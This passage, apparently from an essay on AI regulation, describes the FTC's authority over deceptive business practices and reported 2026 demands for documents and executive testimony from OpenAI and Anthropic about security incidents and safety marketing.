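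The commission's main power is its long-standing authority to act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026) says, citing Axios, that the commission asked both companies for documents on security incidents and for their marketing materials. Curi's *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) reports that the commission has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An investigator would compare the incidents with the marketing to find out whether a company had misled its customers about safety. The commission has long treated broken privacy promises as deception, and it could treat a broken promise about AI safety the same way. But a company can reduce the risk of such a case by promising less, which would not free it from a duty set by law.
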